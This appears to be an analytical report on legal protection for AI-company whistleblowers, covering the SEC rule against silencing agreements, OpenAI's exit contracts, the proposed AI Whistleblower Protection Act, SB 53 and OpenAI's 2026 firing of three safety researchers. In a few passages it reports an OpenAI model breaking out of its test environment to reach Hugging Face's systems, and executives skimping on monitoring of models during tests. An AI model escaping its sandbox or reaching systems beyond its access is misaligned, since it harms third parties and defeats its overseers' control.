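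Clause 5 of OpenAI's leaked exit agreement barred signers from filing charges over the claims they had released, except for "nonwaivable" charges before a government agency. Few employees could tell which charges those are without a lawyer. But letting employees file charges would not make a contract lawful if it also took away their whistleblower award. BlueLinx's agreements let employees file charges too, and the SEC still found that they violated its rules.

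### Was OpenAI covered as a private company?

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in June 2024, and most of the orders Kohn cited were against companies that did. The best precedent for applying the rule to OpenAI is the case against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith $225,000 for separation agreements that required employees to waive whistleblower awards. Jason Burt, who ran the agency's Denver office, said that "both private and public companies" had to comply. Kohn's firm called the Monolith case the first under the rule against a private company that was not a broker or investment adviser.

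The facts also made Monolith a hard case for the SEC. The company had 236 employees, and only 22 agreements contained the waiver, according to the law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023). The agreements expressly allowed people to file charges with any agency, and the waiver mentioned "money damages" and other relief but not awards. The SEC still fined Monolith, but the company settled, so it never asked a judge whether the SEC had authority over it.

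Companies that sell securities privately, without registering them, commonly file a notice called Form D with the SEC. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto also argues in *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide for potential clients, that such a filing may bring a private company within the SEC's whistleblower programme. The form is useful evidence that a company has sold securities, but it isn't essential to the argument, because the laws against securities fraud apply to private sales whether or not the seller files anything. OpenAI's private status was a weak defence, since it had raised billions of dollars from investors and the SEC was already looking into whether it had misled them.

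### When a safety concern is a securities violation

A more serious objection is that the people at OpenAI were mostly worried about dangerous technology, while the rule protects reports about securities law. The firm answers that the two can overlap. Its guide lists "discrepancy between public statements and internal reality" and failure to tell investors about major risks among the things an AI employee can report.

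Suppose a company tells investors that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and an engineer knows that managers skipped the tests to meet a deadline. If a reasonable investor would have considered the skipped tests important, the statement may be securities fraud, and the engineer can take the evidence to the SEC. If the company had not misled investors about its testing, skipping the tests would probably be outside the SEC's authority, however dangerous the model. The guide is too broad when it also lists safety concerns that might interest "any" federal agency as possible violations under the SEC programme.

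The objection does less damage to the complaint about the contracts, because the SEC can punish a restrictive clause without proving any other misconduct, as it did with KBR. But the objection does limit the value of winning, since the SEC could do nothing about many of the dangers that OpenAI's staff feared.

Kohn tried to strengthen the link by telling the SEC that Executive Order 14110, the Biden order on AI that President Trump later revoked, required "nothing less" than swift enforcement. This overstated the order, which created no new securities offence and encouraged independent agencies such as the SEC to act but did not require them to.

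### Who remains unprotected

The rule covers only communication with the SEC. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, stressed this when the Brink's case settled. She agreed that Brink's had broken the rule, but the settlement also required the company to promise that employees could talk to any federal, state or local agency. In *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, Peirce (2022) wrote that the SEC "plainly lacks statutory authority" to impose so broad a requirement. On her view, Kohn's complaint about consent for disclosures to "federal authorities" succeeds only as far as those authorities include the SEC. A clause that stopped an engineer from calling a reporter or an outside safety group would not break the rule.

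Other laws fill some of the gap. The firm's fact sheet on the case invoked the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). The act protects people from trade-secret liability when they confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It covers disclosures to officials at any agency, but again not to the press.

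Protection from retaliation is a separate matter, and it can depend on whether an employee reports to the SEC before being fired. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets whistleblowers recover double their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and he had not done so.

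An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees who report fraud inside the company, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. An OpenAI employee who took a concern about misleading investors only to a manager in 2024 would therefore have had no claim under Dodd-Frank and probably none under Sarbanes-Oxley, though California law might have helped. This makes restrictive contracts more harmful than they first appear, because a clause that delays an employee's report to the SEC also delays the start of Dodd-Frank's protection.

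### What a violation costs

The SEC has no fixed price for a bad clause. The figures for four companies that used them with employees differ enormously:

| Company | Penalty | Agreements | Penalty per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brink's (2022) | $400,000 | roughly 8,000 to 12,000 | $33 to $50 |
| NeuStar (2016) | $180,000 | at least 246 | at most $732 |
| Foot Locker (2026) | $148,000 | about 148 | about $1,000 |
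| Monolith (2023) | $225,000 | 22 | about $10,200 |

None of these penalties was large enough to qualify a whistleblower for an award. J.P. Morgan's $18 million penalty would allow an award of $1.8 million to $5.4 million, but J.P. Morgan was a large brokerage that had silenced hundreds of its customers.

OpenAI would cross the $1 million threshold with 98 agreements at Monolith's rate, but would need more than 1,000 at Foot Locker's. Kohn's clients and his firm therefore had a chance, though not a good one, of being paid for a case about the contracts alone. A finding that OpenAI had also misled investors would probably have been worth far more.

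### Enforcement since the complaint

For about six months after Kohn's letter, the SEC enforced the rule energetically. On September 9, 2024, it announced settlements with seven companies, which together paid more than $3 million, according to the National Law Review. In November, its acting head of enforcement, Sanjay Wadhwa, pointed to the rising penalties. On January 16, 2025, days before Gensler left, the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million. Because that settlement also covered Two Sigma's failure to fix known weaknesses in its investment models, as the National Law Review reported, the amount is a poor guide to the penalty for a restrictive clause alone.

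The next case came sixteen months later, on May 22, 2026, when the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker for making departing employees waive whistleblower awards. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) identifies it as the first such settlement since January 2025 and the first under Paul Atkins. The lawyers at Regulatory Oversight took it as a sign that whistleblower protection remained a priority, while Debevoise's lawyers expected fewer cases, aimed at clauses that the SEC's staff consider clear violations. The sixteen-month gap fits Debevoise's reading better.

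The facts of the Foot Locker case are still unfavorable to OpenAI. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the company began removing the waiver before the agency contacted it and finished by June 2024. The SEC knew of nobody the waiver had silenced. By the time of the order, Foot Locker was no longer listed because Dick's Sporting Goods had bought it. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the SEC acted even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors. So even under Atkins, the SEC can penalize a company for having used a clause it has since dropped. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it would have until May 2029 for an agreement signed at OpenAI in May 2024.

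## The campaign for a whistleblower law for AI workers

The SEC can punish a company for a contract that silences its staff, but it can do little about most of the dangers an AI worker might want to report. Federal law usually protects workers at private companies only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud or unsafe food. If an engineer learns that a new model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, there may be no violation of the law to report.

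The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety only when they come from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's goes further. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the recent example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

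Congress closed this gap for nuclear workers long ago, and the Kohn firm built its early practice on those protections. The firm now argues that AI workers should have the protections Congress has given workers in food, finance and transport. The comparison is a good reason to protect AI workers, but their reports may achieve less, because a nuclear regulator could hold up a plant's licence over a bad weld and no federal agency has that kind of power over an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, but submission is voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

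### The firm's part in the campaign

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats as cosponsors. He had received Kohn's letter of July 1, 2024, and had written to Sam Altman about OpenAI's contracts. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, gives restrictive severance agreements and NDAs as the reason for the bill. The complaint therefore very likely helped bring about the bill, but it was not the only cause. The Right to Warn signers had publicly described the same problem before anyone outside knew of the complaint, and another cosponsor, Brian Schatz, had led the five senators who questioned OpenAI in July 2024.

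As chairman of the NWC, Kohn called the bill "a turning point" for transparency at AI companies. The NWC was one of six organisations that endorsed it at the start. In June 2025 the NWC and 21 other groups sent a letter to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. The signers, listed by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, included the Government Accountability Project, where Kohn once worked, AI policy groups such as Encode AI, and consumer and labour organisations. They wrote that insiders' disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". The NWC also runs a web page where supporters can write to their senators.

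Sophie Luskin, who worked at the firm before joining Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explained the bill in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. She stresses that people who report in good faith would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

Daniel Kokotajlo spoke in support of the bill at National Whistleblower Day in 2025. He wanted an option between staying silent and resigning, where "you can keep your job and quietly talk to relevant regulators", and the bill offers roughly that. It would have done less for Kokotajlo, because it forbids punishing people for making reports, whereas he put his equity at risk by refusing to sign a contract.

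### What the bill would do

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill that would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art or more advanced technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Under the second part of that definition, an engineer who reported a manager for skipping a biological-weapons test could be protected even if the manager had broken no law.

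The worker need only reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions. An engineer who is wrong about a danger is still protected if a sensible colleague with the same information could have made the same mistake.

The bill also limits who may receive the report. The worker can go to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members or committees of Congress, or, within the company, a supervisor or someone with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Protecting internal reports improves on the Dodd-Frank Act, which did not protect Paul Somers because he told his managers first. KKC describes the outside recipients as most federal agencies, "Attorneys General" and Congress. The bill names only the federal Attorney General, although a state attorney general might qualify as a law enforcement agency.

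A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from an airline-safety law, under which the worker only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the Secretary has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The firm has good reason to value this right to sue, because Joseph Macktal's dispute went back and forth between the Labor Department and the courts for sixteen years.

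The firm's summary could mislead a client about deadlines. The firm writes that workers have at least three years to file a claim, but the bill's time limits of three, six and ten years apply only to the lawsuit. The bill sets no limit of its own for the earlier complaint to the Labor Department, and the airline law gives workers 90 days. Someone who relied on the summary and waited a year would probably lose the claim before reaching court.

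A worker who wins a case gets their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' fees. No contract can waive these rights, and no employer can force the worker into private arbitration first.

The bill would stop a company from using an NDA to defeat a worker's claim, but the company could still have every new employee sign the NDA without telling them that part of it is void. KKC therefore overstates the bill's effect by saying it prevents employers from forcing workers to sign restrictive NDAs. The bill has no equivalent of Rule 21F-17(a), which lets the SEC punish a company for the restrictive clause itself. Kohn's complaint against OpenAI depended on that power.

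### Whether to pay AI whistleblowers

The bill offers whistleblowers no awards. KKC explains that Congress usually creates awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. Awards depend on such standards because the money comes from penalties, and a company pays no penalty for releasing a dangerous model if doing so breaks no law.

The firm's statistics support awards more than they support the bill. It points out that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70 per cent, of the civil fraud money the federal government recovered between 1987 and 2023. Much of that came through the False Claims Act, which pays successful whistleblowers a share. The figure therefore reflects what people report when they may be paid for it. It also concerns fraud against the government, where the loss is in dollars and a court can order repayment.

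High pay at AI companies strengthens the argument for awards. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. An engineer who lost a year's work at that pay and then won under the bill would get double back pay of about $1.1 million if the court counted the equity, but only $480,000 to $620,000 if it didn't. Neither sum would make up for a lost career if the industry's few other employers quietly declined to hire her.

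But awards could also distort what reaches the government. Contingent-fee lawyers would favour cases with large penalties here too, and the size of a penalty may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. An engineer with a chance of a large payment might have less reason to try her own managers first, even when they could fix the problem quickly. Protection from retaliation carries less of that risk, because it pays only people who have lost something. The firm deserves credit for campaigning for a bill that would bring it no share of any award, though employers would pay the firm's fees in retaliation cases the firm won.

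### California's higher threshold

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. But it covers reports of danger only if the danger is "catastrophic", a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill has no such figure. A worker who believed that a chatbot was encouraging a handful of teenagers to harm themselves could probably report a "substantial and specific" danger under the federal bill, but that danger would fall far short of California's threshold.

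SB 53 also covers fewer people than the federal bill. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out an engineer in another department who comes across a problem by chance. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill in one respect, because it forbids developers to make contracts that prevent these employees from reporting and the federal bill does not.

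### Proposed changes and likely objections

In July 2026, two groups that support the federal bill proposed amendments to it. They were the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank.

They objected first to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". According to Gitau and colleagues, no other federal whistleblower law has such a test, and a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the worker had nothing to report. They overstate the burden when they say the worker would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But a junior engineer often cannot see what executives are doing about a danger, and so may struggle to form a reasonable belief about their response. Deleting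 the phrase would remove this problem with little downside.

The proposal most relevant to OpenAI's old contracts would copy Rule 21F-17(a) and forbid employers to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected reports, including by contract. Another would state that back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues think courts would probably let a worker recover vested equity under the current text, but that the law on unvested equity is unsettled.

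They would also:

- protect outside evaluators, who test a company's models without being its employees or contractors;
- cover reports of violations of state AI laws;
- presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report, unless it can show otherwise;
- protect workers whose visas depend on their employer;
- fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each violation.

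For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that fine could reach $50 million.

Employers have made little public case against the bill, but they might object to its breadth. Its definition of "employer" covers almost anyone in business who pays for work, not just OpenAI and its rivals. Its definition of "artificial intelligence" includes much ordinary software that learns from data, with an exception for common products such as word processors. The bill would protect a bank employee who reported that a loan-screening program broke federal lending law. A business could fairly complain that Congress was creating a general whistleblower law for everyone who uses such software. Supporters could answer that a biased loan program is a harm worth reporting, but that differs from their main argument, which is about catastrophic danger.

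Companies also have secrets worth protecting, and a safety report may contain details of how a model works. The bill addresses this concern by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to journalists. Gitau and colleagues propose also protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They acknowledge that this would be new in American law. It would probably be the hardest of their amendments to pass.

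### The bill in Congress

The bill has support from both parties but has made almost no progress on its own. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, shows no later action. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has since become its seventh sponsor. Two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, took up a companion bill in the House.

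In June 2026, Grassley and Coons introduced protections nearly identical to those in the original bill as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors, though the original bill already did. It is unclear what happened to the amendment. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

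The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the original bill will lapse if it has not passed by then. Grassley would have to reintroduce it and wait for a committee to take it up.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 shows a limit to the protection the bill would provide. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a public letter, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from speaking freely. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

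Korbak said OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to Constantin, OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny.

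Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI may have objected to how the researchers shared information, while the researchers saw the sharing as safety work. Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because leakers use them and so do many people who just value privacy. OpenAI has not publicly said what information it believes the researchers passed on.

If the bill had been law, it probably would not have protected their contact with Greenblatt, because he was not a regulator, a law enforcement officer or a member of Congress, and he did not work for OpenAI. Korbak would have a better argument about METR. The bill protects reports to another person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, and METR was investigating at OpenAI's request. A court might accept that this counts as working for OpenAI, but METR is independent, and the argument would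 be weaker if OpenAI was not paying it. Korbak would also need to show that he had reported a possible AI violation or security lapse. Routine cooperation with an evaluator might not count.

The researchers might have a stronger case if they relied on what they had said inside OpenAI. If any of them had warned a manager about a substantial danger, and that warning contributed to the dismissal, the bill would apply. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired that researcher over the Signal chats anyway. A court could order both sides to produce the evidence, which the press cannot do and the researchers cannot do through their public letter.

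Members of Congress have asked for some of that evidence. Greg Casar of Texas led the House Democrats' letter of October 29, which contained eleven sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. The members asked for answers by November 13, but a letter of this kind cannot compel a reply.

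The letter also described an earlier warning that the bill would have protected more clearly. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time, according to a New York Times report the members cited. If OpenAI had punished those employees, they could have argued that they had reported a danger to executives who had the authority to act but failed to respond to it.

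The amendment protecting outside evaluators would let people like Greenblatt report what they learn about a company, but it would not add them to the list of people the company's own staff can safely talk to. The proposed protection for public disclosure might cover such contact if the staff had first tried official channels without success or had good reason to think them futile.
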